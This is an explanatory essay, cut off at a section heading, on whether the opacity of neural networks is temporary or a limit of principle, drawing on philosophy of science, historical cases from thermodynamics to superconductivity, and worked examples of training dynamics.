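# Whether the Opacity of Neural Networks Is Temporary or a Limit of Principle

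## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the steps, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers used in them, adjusting those numbers until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Neural networks now recognise images, forecast the weather and write text and computer code, but the people who build them usually cannot say why a given network produces the output it does. A system is called opaque when people can inspect or run it but cannot explain why it behaves as it does. Some researchers expect a theory to end this opacity, as theories have ended earlier puzzles in physics. Others think that complexity, computation or self-reference will always prevent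 such an explanation.

### What a network is and how training sets its weights

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input as a list of numbers, and the last holds the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers, although anyone with the program can inspect them. Each connection between two units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to the next layer. One common function, max(0, z), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function must be nonlinear, because otherwise a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

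For one hidden layer the whole network fits on a line:

y = w · max(0, Wx + b) + c

Here x is the input, W and b are the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and w and c are those of the output layer.

A very small case shows what an explanation of such a thing looks like. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and ask for an output of 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

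Inputs of 1 and 0 give hidden values of 1 and 0 and an output of 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give hidden values of 2 and 1 and an output of 0. The first hidden unit counts the ones, the second responds only when both inputs are on, and the output uses the second to cancel the count. This explanation isn't written in the weights, so a reader has to supply the ideas of counting and cancelling, then check that they fit. That takes a minute with two hidden units, but many networks are far larger. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) describes a network with hundreds of hidden layers as having hundreds of millions of adjustable weights, and large language models can have hundreds of billions.

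Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a learning system by four ingredients: an architecture (the layout of layers and functions), a dataset, a task in the form of a loss (a number that measures how badly the network does on the data), and a learning rule. The standard rule is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

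The symbol θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss, and ∇L for the list of slopes showing how steeply the loss would rise as each weight increased. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The computer starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a network with a single weight w computes wx, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the target 6. Let the loss be the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6. The next two steps take it to 2.92 and 2.984, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Nobody typed in the 3, although in this case anybody could have. But nobody knows which hundred billion numbers would make a program translate French, so people train a network to do it instead of writing one.

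The designers specify the layout, the data, the loss and the learning rule, and the training procedure produces the result. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel notes that a machine learning system therefore contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Textbooks cover the learning algorithm in full, and the complaint about opacity is mostly about the learned one.

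### Full access without an explanation

Calling neural networks opaque is odd because researchers can observe so much of them. Simon and colleagues point out that scientists who study complex systems often have to infer the governing equations from observation, while deep learning's "equations of motion" are already written down. An experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and can rerun training with one thing changed, which few sciences allow. Simon and colleagues conclude that the central obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, because the ingredients interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways and no one has yet found a simple description of the data.

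Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean a lack of access, so their claim does not deny that networks are opaque in the sense that matters to the dispute, which is a lack of explanation. Complexity may be the cause of opacity in this sense. Sullivan quotes one of the builders of Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from hospital records, as saying "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta 2018) reports that two theoretical neuroscientists, Gao and Ganguli, had made the same observation about artificial networks in general. Researchers have the complete wiring, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and the entire history of the network's development, but they still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works. Gao and Ganguli add that it is unclear what would even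 count as such an understanding.

### Kinds of opacity

The complaint that nobody knows why a neural network does what it does conflates two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs, and training-opaque when they cannot explain how its training data led to its weights.

Inference-opacity and training-opacity also have different causes. One way to find them is to add a single suspected property to a model that everyone can follow and see whether people can still follow it. People can follow a small decision tree, which is a nested set of if-then questions, but not one with a million questions, even though each question is just as simple. Size alone therefore seems enough to cause inference-opacity, but it is not enough to cause training-opacity. An older statistical spam filter may hold millions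 of numbers, but each is a word frequency that a clerk could recount from the data. Training-opacity comes from feeding in examples in small batches, one after another, as gradient descent usually does. Even a network with two weights can end up with different values for them if the same examples arrive in a different order. Nonlinearity, which is often blamed for opacity, does not seem to cause it on this test, since taxpayers can follow income tax brackets, which are nonlinear.

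Real networks have all these properties at once, so a test that adds them one at a time could miss their combined effects. Even a very large model can be easy to understand if it has a short summary. A decision tree with a million branches that answers "yes" to every even number and "no" to every odd one can be explained in one sentence. Size makes a model hard to understand only when no such summary is available, and the two sides disagree mostly about whether large networks have one.

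Creel classifies opacity differently, setting aside trade secrets and lay ignorance to consider only the opacity that skilled people face even with full access. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with specific hardware and data. Any of these can be missing while the others are present. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, but found errors in the code only when they compared two standard software packages. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data even when the algorithm and code are correct.

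Creel grants that someone with the weights and input of a moderately sized network can trace each unit's response and arrive at the output. In that sense, they have access to the network's realisation in code. But they still do not know why the network classified a picture correctly, how much each unit contributed, or why another network would classify it differently. They lack functional transparency, which here means knowledge of the algorithm the network has learned.

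Most of the philosophical literature starts from a definition of opacity written for computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in the first sense may be temporary, since the person could learn the missing elements later. Essential opacity rules this out, and Humphreys applies it to most processes in computational science, on the ground that no human can examine and justify every step.

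Humphreys's "essential" opacity is less permanent than the word suggests. He considers what would happen if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, and concludes that the opacity between model and application would disappear. People still couldn't check a billion steps, but they would no longer need to. Essential opacity in his sense therefore depends on the method used to reach an answer, and someone may still find a different method.

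Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, questions what counts as an "epistemically relevant element". If the elements are large chunks of the computation, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also defends treating opacity as a matter of degree. Beisbart's definition is more useful for neural networks, because a list of a hundred billion weights would include all the elements without explaining why the network produces its outputs.

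### What it would mean to understand one

"Understand" is at least as ambiguous. A person who claims to understand a network might mean that they can predict its outputs. Prediction alone is a poor test, because anyone who has the weights can predict the outputs by running the network, though predicting them without running it is much harder. The person might mean that they can control the network, which developers do fairly well. Sullivan observes that the builders of Deep Patient knew enough about training to make intelligent changes and improve the predictions, while the workings of the finished model stayed obscure. The person might instead mean that they know a short law, such as one that gives a network's error from its size and the amount of data. Learning mechanics, the quantitative theory of training that Simon and colleagues propose, is concerned with laws of this kind. Or the person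 might mean that they can trace a mechanism by finding the parts that matter and saying what each one computes, as with the counting and cancelling units above. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this for large networks, in terms of features and circuits.

Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. A law that predicts the average error of a thousand networks does not explain why one network misread a particular sentence, and a full account of one mechanism may be useless for predicting what more training will do.

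Chirimuuta argues that prediction and understanding can even conflict. She takes her standard for understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without doing the exact calculation. Her example is the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement. In 1986 neuroscientists introduced a decoder, a method for reading an intended arm movement from the firing of cells in this area. It assumed that each cell has a preferred direction, that its firing falls off as the cosine of the angle between the movement and that direction, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers now think both the cosine rule and the even spread are false. But the decoder remained useful for nearly three decades, partly because the brain compensates for the resulting bias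 when the decoder runs in real time. Anyone could also work out in their head what it would do. Later decoders predict better but are harder to understand.

Her cases show that accuracy and intelligibility diverged in one science, but not that they must diverge. De Regt's standard also depends on the skills and background of the scientists who apply it, so a model that nobody can reason with today may be intelligible to later scientists trained with better concepts.

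Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. She argues that the obstacle to the second is often "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Deep Patient, which its makers tested on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, is an intermediate case. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, probably because doctors screen for it so routinely that the tests carry little information, which suggests that the model partly tracks physicians' decisions instead of the course of disease. The third network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site portraits. Its makers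 offered it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but by their own account it also picked up grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones. If the three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much understanding they provide, opacity cannot explain the difference.

Sullivan's argument seems right, but it may show less than it appears to. Beisbart replies in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that a network that merely predicts a fact gives people an understanding of why the fact holds only if it contains an explanation that they can recognise, have grounds to accept, and can reason with. Usually they do not know whether the network contains one. He accepts that scientists can extract useful information from networks in a longer investigation, so his view is closer to Sullivan's than it first appears. Sullivan herself allows that a black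 box can prevent people from understanding *how the model works*. Her argument makes opacity less of a problem for a doctor who wants to learn about moles, but it does not make the network any less opaque to someone who wants to know how it works.

### The two theses and the grounds for a limit

Both sides agree that large networks are opaque now. One side attributes the opacity to a theory gap and thinks it would end if people found the right concepts and mathematics. The other attributes it to a limit of principle and thinks no concepts, mathematics or effort would end it.

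The claims that opacity is temporary and that it is a limit of principle are both unclear until someone specifies which question about the network needs an answer and what "understand" means. Opacity could be temporary for the average course of training but a limit of principle for explaining single outputs. The two claims also need different evidence. Finding a theory would show that the opacity was temporary. Establishing a limit takes an argument, ideally a proof, and another thirty years without a theory would not be enough, because unsolved problems look much the same whether or not they have solutions.

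Some opacity is hard to classify as either temporary or a limit of principle. Creel objects to the idea that a human's ability to examine each step makes a long computation transparent "in principle", since examining them all may take longer than a human lifetime. In such a case an explanation exists but no one could ever reach it, and people who claim a limit do not always say whether this is what they mean.

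They rest the claim on four different grounds.

1. There is too much content. A network that has absorbed a large part of what people have written may simply contain an enormous number of separate facts and habits, and then no faithful explanation can be short. A telephone directory is like this. Nothing about it is mysterious, and no theory will compress it to a page.

2. The computation has no simpler description. Here the content can be tiny. A rule of one line, applied over and over, may produce a pattern that nobody can foretell except by applying the rule. In a passage that Creel quotes from an earlier book, Humphreys writes of processes whose interaction "is its own simplest description". For networks the claim would be that running one is the only way to learn what it does. This would rule out shortcuts to a prediction. It is less clear that it would rule out knowing the mechanism,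 since in the one-line case everybody knows the rule.

3. A short explanation exists, but finding it is too hard. A well-encrypted message has a brief explanation, namely the plain text and the key, and a codebreaker with every computer on Earth may still not find it. If networks resemble ciphers in this respect, the obstacle is the search, and someone who was handed the answer could follow it without difficulty.

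4. The explainer is the wrong kind of thing. One version is logical: a system that tries to predict itself completely can run into contradiction, because it may act on the prediction and falsify it. Another is about capacity, and the economist Friedrich Hayek held a form of it: a mind cannot explain in full detail something as complex as itself. Both versions depend on who is doing the explaining, so a bar on a network that studies itself, or on an unaided human who studies a network, might not apply to a larger system that looks on from outside.

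## How did physicists and engineers close such gaps before?

People who expect a theory of neural networks often argue from precedent. Engineers have built machines that no one could yet explain, physicists have measured effects that went unexplained for decades, and a theory often came later. Simon and colleagues mention steam engines and flight as technologies that came before the science behind them. The strength of this argument depends on what the theories explained and on which problems people tend to leave out when they list precedents.

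### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen built the first piston steam engine in 1712. In 1769 James Watt patented his main improvement, a separate cold vessel for condensing the steam, which let the cylinder stay hot. By the 1820s steam engines were very important to the economy, and builders had improved them mostly by trial and error. Nobody knew the maximum work a given amount of heat could yield, or whether another vapour, such as alcohol, would do better than steam.

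The French military engineer Sadi Carnot settled both questions in 1824 in *Reflections on the motive power of heat*. He left aside boilers and valves and considered any engine that takes in heat at a high temperature and gives off heat at a low one. He imagined an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. If some other engine got more work out of the same heat, its owner could use part of that work to run the ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to the boiler, and still have work left over. Carnot took this to be impossible. So no engine can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one, whatever its fluid or design.

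Carnot thought of heat as a substance that an engine neither makes nor uses up, which is false. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the argument around 1850, on top of the new law of energy conservation, and the conclusion survived. With temperatures in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, it reads:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

For a boiler at 373 K, where water boils at ordinary pressure, and surroundings at 293 K, about room temperature, the bound is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. At least 79 of every 100 joules of heat that enter the engine must leave as waste, however good the workmanship. A brochure from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives the efficiency of engines in Carnot's time as about 2%, roughly a tenth of the bound, though the comparison is rough because some of the heat from the coal never reached the steam. An engineer with the formula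 knows that better workmanship can raise efficiency by at most about a factor of ten, and that going further requires hotter steam. At 473 K the bound rises to 38%.

This formula gives a limit and the two quantities that determine it, but nobody can use it to design a valve or track a molecule of steam.

### Wings

Flight is closer to the situation with neural networks, because the equations came first. Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes wrote down the equations for a fluid with friction between 1822 and 1845, long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But hardly anyone could solve them for a wing. Theorists who dropped the friction to make the equations easier got the absurd result that Jean d'Alembert had found in 1752, that a body moving steadily through the fluid has no drag. The Wrights tested about two hundred small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and worked from the measurements.

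In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl worked out where friction matters. Air sticks to the surface of a wing, so friction is never negligible there, but it is negligible almost everywhere else. Prandtl therefore treated a thin boundary layer next to the surface separately from the rest of the flow. Its thickness is of the order of

L / √Re, with Re = UL/ν

where L is the distance from the front of the wing to the back, U is the speed, ν is a measure of the air's viscosity (about 0.000015 m²/s), and Re is called the Reynolds number. For a wing 1.5 metres deep at 15 metres per second, Re is about 1.5 million and L/√Re is a little over a millimetre. The actual layer is several times thicker, but still tiny next to the wing. Outside it the frictionless equations work well. Inside it the full equations shrink to a form that people can solve. The layer produces drag, and when it comes away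 from the upper surface the wing stalls.

Lift had a theory of its own by then. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski showed, between 1902 and 1906, that it depends on a single aggregate quantity, the circulation Γ, which measures how strongly the air flows around the wing on top of its general motion past it:

lift per metre of wing = ρUΓ

Here ρ is the density of the air. Designers could now estimate the lift of a new shape before building it, without tracking individual parcels of air.

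### Superconductors

The physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4.2 K in 1911 and found that its electrical resistance vanished. Physicists took forty-six years to explain why. They couldn't have done so in 1911 because the explanation needs quantum mechanics, which they developed only in the 1920s. Bohr, Heisenberg and Feynman were among those who then tried to explain it and failed.

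Physicists had partial descriptions of superconductivity long before they had a mechanism. Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found in 1933 that a superconductor expels magnetic fields, and Fritz and Heinz London wrote equations for this two years later. In 1950 Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau described the superconducting state with one quantity, an order parameter, which is zero above the transition temperature and grows as the temperature falls below it. Their theory worked well, although they did not know what the quantity stood for. The same year, experimenters found that heavier isotopes of mercury become superconducting at slightly lower temperatures, which suggested that atomic vibrations were part of the cause.

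Leon Cooper then showed in 1956 that two electrons in a cold metal will form a pair if they attract each other at all. The metal's vibrating atoms can supply this attraction. In 1957 John Bardeen, Cooper and Robert Schrieffer extended the result to all the electrons at once. Physicists could calculate from their theory that, in any metal where the attraction is weak, the energy needed to break a pair is about 3.5kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the transition temperature. Aluminium and tin come close to this. In lead, where the attraction is strong, the energy is above 4kT.

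Physicists explained superconductivity in 1957, after some of the best of them had failed for forty-five years. A year earlier, someone could have mistaken that record of failure for evidence of a limit. Simon and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that competent people have sought a theory of deep learning for decades, noting that the major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop.

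### Critical points

If water boils in a sealed vessel at rising temperature and pressure, the liquid gets less dense and the vapour denser, until at 647 K the difference disappears. This is the critical point. Just below it the difference in density follows a power law:

density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β

where T_c is the critical temperature. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted measurements for eight substances, including neon, oxygen and methane. After he rescaled them they fell on one curve, with β close to 1/3. Some magnets lose their magnetisation on heating with nearly the same exponent, though a magnet and a boiling liquid seem to have nothing to do with each other. Older theories, which replaced the surroundings of each particle with an average, gave β = 1/2 for everything. They got the sameness right and the number wrong.

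Kenneth Wilson accounted for both in 1971 with a method called the renormalization group, which built on an idea Leo Kadanoff had published in 1966. The method is to replace each small group of particles with a single variable, work out what law the new variables obey, and then repeat both steps on those variables. It is a form of coarse-graining, the replacement of many detailed variables with a few aggregate ones that obey laws of their own.

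A chain of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, is simple enough to do exactly. Let K be the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature. Sum over both directions of every second magnet, and the remaining ones obey the same law with a new coupling K′:

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The function tanh K rises from 0 towards 1 as K increases from zero. If tanh K starts at 0.76, it falls to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and then 0.01 over four rounds. Magnets that are far apart in the original chain therefore hardly affect each other, and the chain cannot stay magnetised at any temperature above absolute zero.

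In three dimensions the sums need approximations, and there is a borderline temperature, the critical point, at which blurring leaves the coupling unchanged. A real material has many other properties, such as the layout of its crystal or the exact force between molecules at short range, but near the critical point the influence of almost all of them shrinks with each round of blurring. So a liquid and a magnet that start from quite different laws end up with the same one. The number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of whatever is doing the ordering (whether it can point only up or down, or in any direction) still matter, and they fix the exponent. For ordinary fluids and up-or-down magnets, theorists calculate that β is about 0.326, which agrees with experiment.

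This is probably the most encouraging of the four cases for anyone hoping for a theory of networks, because Wilson's method explains why people can ignore the details. Simon and colleagues list it as the physical counterpart of behaviours that recur across very different networks. But it yields exponents and classes of materials, and nobody uses it to predict where a particular water molecule will go.

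### Better theories do not always predict better

Better prediction is an unreliable sign that a gap has closed. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on brain research in The Transmitter, gives the standard example, which comes from astronomy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' positions well for a thousand years. When Newton's theory replaced it, the predictions barely improved, but a single law now covered every orbit, falling apples and the tides.

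The essay leaves out Kepler, who complicates its history. Tables based on Copernicus's Sun-centred system were indeed hardly better than Ptolemaic ones. But the tables Kepler published in 1627, sixty years before Newton's *Principia*, used elliptical orbits and cut the errors for a planet like Mars from degrees to minutes of arc. The essay's point holds better for Newton's advance over Kepler, because Newton derived Kepler's three separate planetary laws from one force, at first with little improvement in the tables.

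A system can also predict well without containing the short law. The Transmitter describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and his colleagues, who simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on the results. The transformer predicted future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the gravitational forces, it produced nonsense, and the implied law of gravity changed with the subset of data they looked at. Good predictions alone are therefore poor evidence that a network contains a compact theory, though one network's failure doesn't establish that networks in general cannot find such laws.

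### Gaps that stayed open, or closed differently

Turbulence is the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. The equations that describe it are the ones Prandtl simplified, and they are about 180 years old. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* explains that in most cases no explicit formula gives the position of the fluid at every future time. Engineers can calculate the flow step by step, within the limits of their computers, but they have no theory that gives the average drag or mixing directly.

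The difficulty shows up as soon as someone tries to average. Osborne Reynolds did this in 1895. He split the velocity u at each point into a mean U and a fluctuation u′, and averaged the equations. These contain velocities multiplied together, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

mean of u² = U² + mean of u′²

So the equation for the mean flow includes an unknown, the mean of u′². We can write an equation for that too, but it includes averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, the equation for those includes averages of four, and the chain never ends. Engineers cut the chain off with a guess that they fit to experiments. In 1941, Andrey Kolmogorov used an argument about scales to find that the average squared difference in velocity between two points grows roughly as the distance to the power 2/3. Measurements agree fairly well, but nobody has derived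 this from the equations without further assumptions, and related statistics deviate from his theory's predictions.

This problem remains unsolved, and the proof announced in 2026 concerns a different question about the same equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered $1 million since 2000 for an answer to that question, which is whether the motion of an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a "blow-up"). On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that a blow-up is possible, and included a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) took the Lean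 check as good reason for confidence in the result.

The proof relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid. Clay's official statement of the problem allows one, though Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls this a controversial loophole. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time with the review. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

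Even if both claims hold, the problem of turbulence remains unsolved. A blow-up is a special event in an idealised fluid, while a theory of turbulence would describe the ordinary statistics of real fluids. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* notes that the proof will not change how water moves through a pipe. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Milenyum Ödülü Problemine yapay zeka imzası*, citing a report in *Nature*, says researchers consider it an exaggeration to call turbulence solved.

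Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that OpenAI's solution isn't telling mathematicians much. In 2026 Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified it. Yet Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge admits he does not fully understand it. A theory of neural networks could conceivably also be correct and machine-checked without anyone being able to explain its main idea. The networks would remain opaque until people had worked through the theory.

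High-temperature superconductors are a harder case for the argument from precedent, because physicists had already explained ordinary superconductors. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a copper-oxide ceramic that superconducts at around 30 K, and others soon found related materials that do so above 90 K. Most physicists doubt that atomic vibrations, the basis of the 1957 theory, can account for this. After forty years, with far better instruments than Bardeen had, they still have no generally accepted explanation. The electrons in these materials repel one another strongly, so theorists cannot start from independent electrons and add a small correction. The Hubbard model, the usual simplified model of these materials, fits on one line, but nobody has solved it exactly in two dimensions.

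Newton could solve the motion of two bodies under gravity, and mathematicians hoped to solve the three-body problem in a similar way, but they eventually proved that this was impossible. They had looked for conserved quantities, like energy, because each one removes an unknown, and with enough of them the problem reduces to ordinary integrals. In 1887 Heinrich Bruns proved that there were no algebraic ones beyond those already known. Henri Poincaré soon ruled out a wider class, and found orbits so irregular that he didn't attempt to draw them.

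This is a real limit, and people who think networks have one should want a comparable proof. But it is narrow, because the proofs excluded only a certain kind of formula. In 1912 Karl Sundman found an infinite series that gives the motion in almost every case, though getting a useful answer from it would require adding up a number of terms that is itself millions of digits long. Mission planners routinely compute three-body orbits numerically, and Poincaré's geometrical methods gave a fairly good understanding of why the motion is irregular.

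In protein folding, by contrast, prediction came before explanation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have known since the 1960s that for many proteins the sequence of the chain is enough to determine the shape. In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network built by the company DeepMind, predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. The Transmitter complains that AlphaFold contains no explanatory model that a person could absorb and reason with. That is mostly fair, although theorists could already explain in general how proteins fold so fast. The energy of the chain tends to fall as it approaches its final shape, so it needn't search all the possibilities. But theorists could not use this account to work out the shape of a given protein, which they can now get from a network that nobody can explain.

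### How far the precedents go

The list of successes is a biased sample, because textbooks teach the puzzles that somebody solved. Simon and colleagues compare the tools of deep learning theory with the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, all of which worked. The comparison may well be apt, but it includes no failures, so it can't give us a success rate. Counting open problems as failures would be no better, since superconductivity would have counted as one in 1956, a year before physicists explained it.

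A fair sample would be a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The mathematician David Hilbert made such a list of 23 problems in 1900, and mathematicians have since solved most of them at least in part. By 1963 they had shown that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the first, and in 1970 they proved that the general method he asked for in the tenth cannot exist. Mathematics is not physics, and a few of Hilbert's problems were too vague to count, but unlike the usual list of precedents, his includes both problems that were solved and problems that proved impossible to solve as he had hoped.

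Another objection is that people design steam engines and wings, whereas training produces a network's weights. Newcomen knew what each valve in his engine was for and lacked only the general principle. With a trained network, people lack the general principle and also don't know what the parts are for.

The objection is right about engines, but nobody designed mercury or water either, and theories of them succeeded. The more important difference seems to be whether the parts are interchangeable. One water molecule is like another, so averaging over them loses little that matters. The weights of a trained network are all different, and the network would stop working if someone shuffled them within a layer, because its usefulness depends on their particular arrangement. Physics-style theories might therefore do well on questions where the arrangement matters little, such as how fast the average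 error falls during training, and badly on questions such as what one network has learned about French verbs. Simon and colleagues accept something like this, and write that their theory "will not and should not aim to describe everything".

### What the closed cases had in common

The four closed cases share some features that are more useful than the fact that they closed. In each case, people could repeat the effect and get the same numbers, and someone found a few aggregate variables related by a law. Most of the fine detail stopped mattering at the scale of interest, and a person could solve a simple case completely.

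| | Repeatable regularity | Aggregate variables | Details that wash out | Solvable simple case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Work obtained from a given amount of fuel | Heat, work, temperature | The fluid and the design of the engine | An ideal reversible engine |
| Wings | Lift and drag in a wind tunnel | Circulation, Reynolds number | Friction outside the boundary layer | Smooth flow along a flat plate |
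| Superconductors | A sharp transition temperature, expelled magnetic fields | The order parameter, the energy needed to break a pair | Most of what distinguishes one metal from another | A single pair of electrons |
| Critical points | The same exponent in unlike materials | Density difference or magnetisation, distance from the critical temperature | Crystal layout, short-range forces | Chains and flat sheets of up-or-down magnets |

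These four cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show that the conditions are sufficient. Turbulence suggests that some of the conditions are not enough on their own. It has repeatable regularities, including Kolmogorov's, and a solvable simple case, the smooth flow of a slow fluid through a pipe. But it lacks aggregate variables that obey a closed law, because Reynolds's averages always depend on further averages.

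Only some of the four conditions can be checked before a theory exists. Guggenheim had his curve twenty-six years before Wilson explained it, and Lars Onsager solved the flat sheet of magnets in 1944, so physicists could have seen by then that critical points met two of the conditions. They had to produce the theory to establish whether the right variables existed and whether the details would turn out not to matter. A regularity in the way networks train is therefore a good reason to look for a theory, but it does not guarantee that there is one.

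## How much of training follows from a few principles?

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that the training of neural networks already shows most of the features that let physicists close earlier gaps. They call the theory they want learning mechanics, by analogy with classical mechanics. The gradient moves a network through the space of its possible weights, as a force moves an object through physical space, until the network settles somewhere the loss is low. They want the theory to be accurate in typical cases. Earlier theorists of machine learning mostly proved guarantees for the worst case, which turned out too weak to explain how well large networks do.

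The paper offers five kinds of evidence: simplified networks with exact solutions, limits such as infinite width, short empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and behaviour that recurs in very different networks. Several of the fourteen authors did some of the work they cite, so the paper is closer to a manifesto than a neutral survey. But the core of several results is simple enough to check by hand.

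### A network simple enough to solve

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinear function. Its output is w₂w₁x. Suppose the right answer is always sx, where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. For inputs of typical size 1 the loss is

L = ½(s − w₂w₁)²

A single weight could compute everything that the product w₂w₁ can, but it would train differently. If the learning rate is tiny, the steps blur into a continuous movement in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

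dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₂w₁), dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₂w₁)

Write u for the product w₁w₂, which is what the network has learned so far. By the product rule, du/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u). Weights that start equal stay equal, so both squares are u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until its food runs short. While u is small it grows in proportion to itself, so for a long time almost nothing seems to happen. Then it shoots up and levels off at s. Starting from a small value u₀, it reaches half of s at

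t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

If u₀ is 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at t ≈ 0.75 and one of strength 1 at t ≈ 2.3. At t = 1 the network has learned 88% of the first and 7% of the second. The stronger pattern is learned first only because the network has two layers. With a single weight w in place of the product, the equation would be dw/dt = s − w, and a weight starting at zero would reach half of s at t ≈ 0.69 whatever the value of s.

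Equal weights stay equal because training conserves the difference w₁² − w₂², which changes at the rate 2w₁w₂(s − u) − 2w₂w₁(s − u) = 0. Theorists traced this conservation law, which they had first taken for a curiosity of linear networks, to a symmetry. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, and this symmetry leads to a conserved quantity for the same reason that symmetries do in physics. Hidden units that compute max(0, z) have the same symmetry, so a similar law holds for more realistic networks. Training with finite steps and random batches of examples breaks it slightly.

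In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations for linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They assumed the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights already line up with the task. The training equations then split into separate copies of one small equation, one for each pattern in the correlations between inputs and outputs. If the data were a list of living things and their properties, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. The network would learn the first distinction in a sudden step, pause, and then learn the second.

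A linear network is a poor stand-in for a real one because it cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Still, real networks seem to learn in a similar order, often picking up simple functions before complicated ones. Simon and colleagues list several changes that strengthen this tendency, including smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches. The exact timing does not carry over from linear networks. Theorists have solved some special networks that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, but they have not found a general solvable model of that kind, and Simon and colleagues list finding one as their first open problem.

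### Very wide networks

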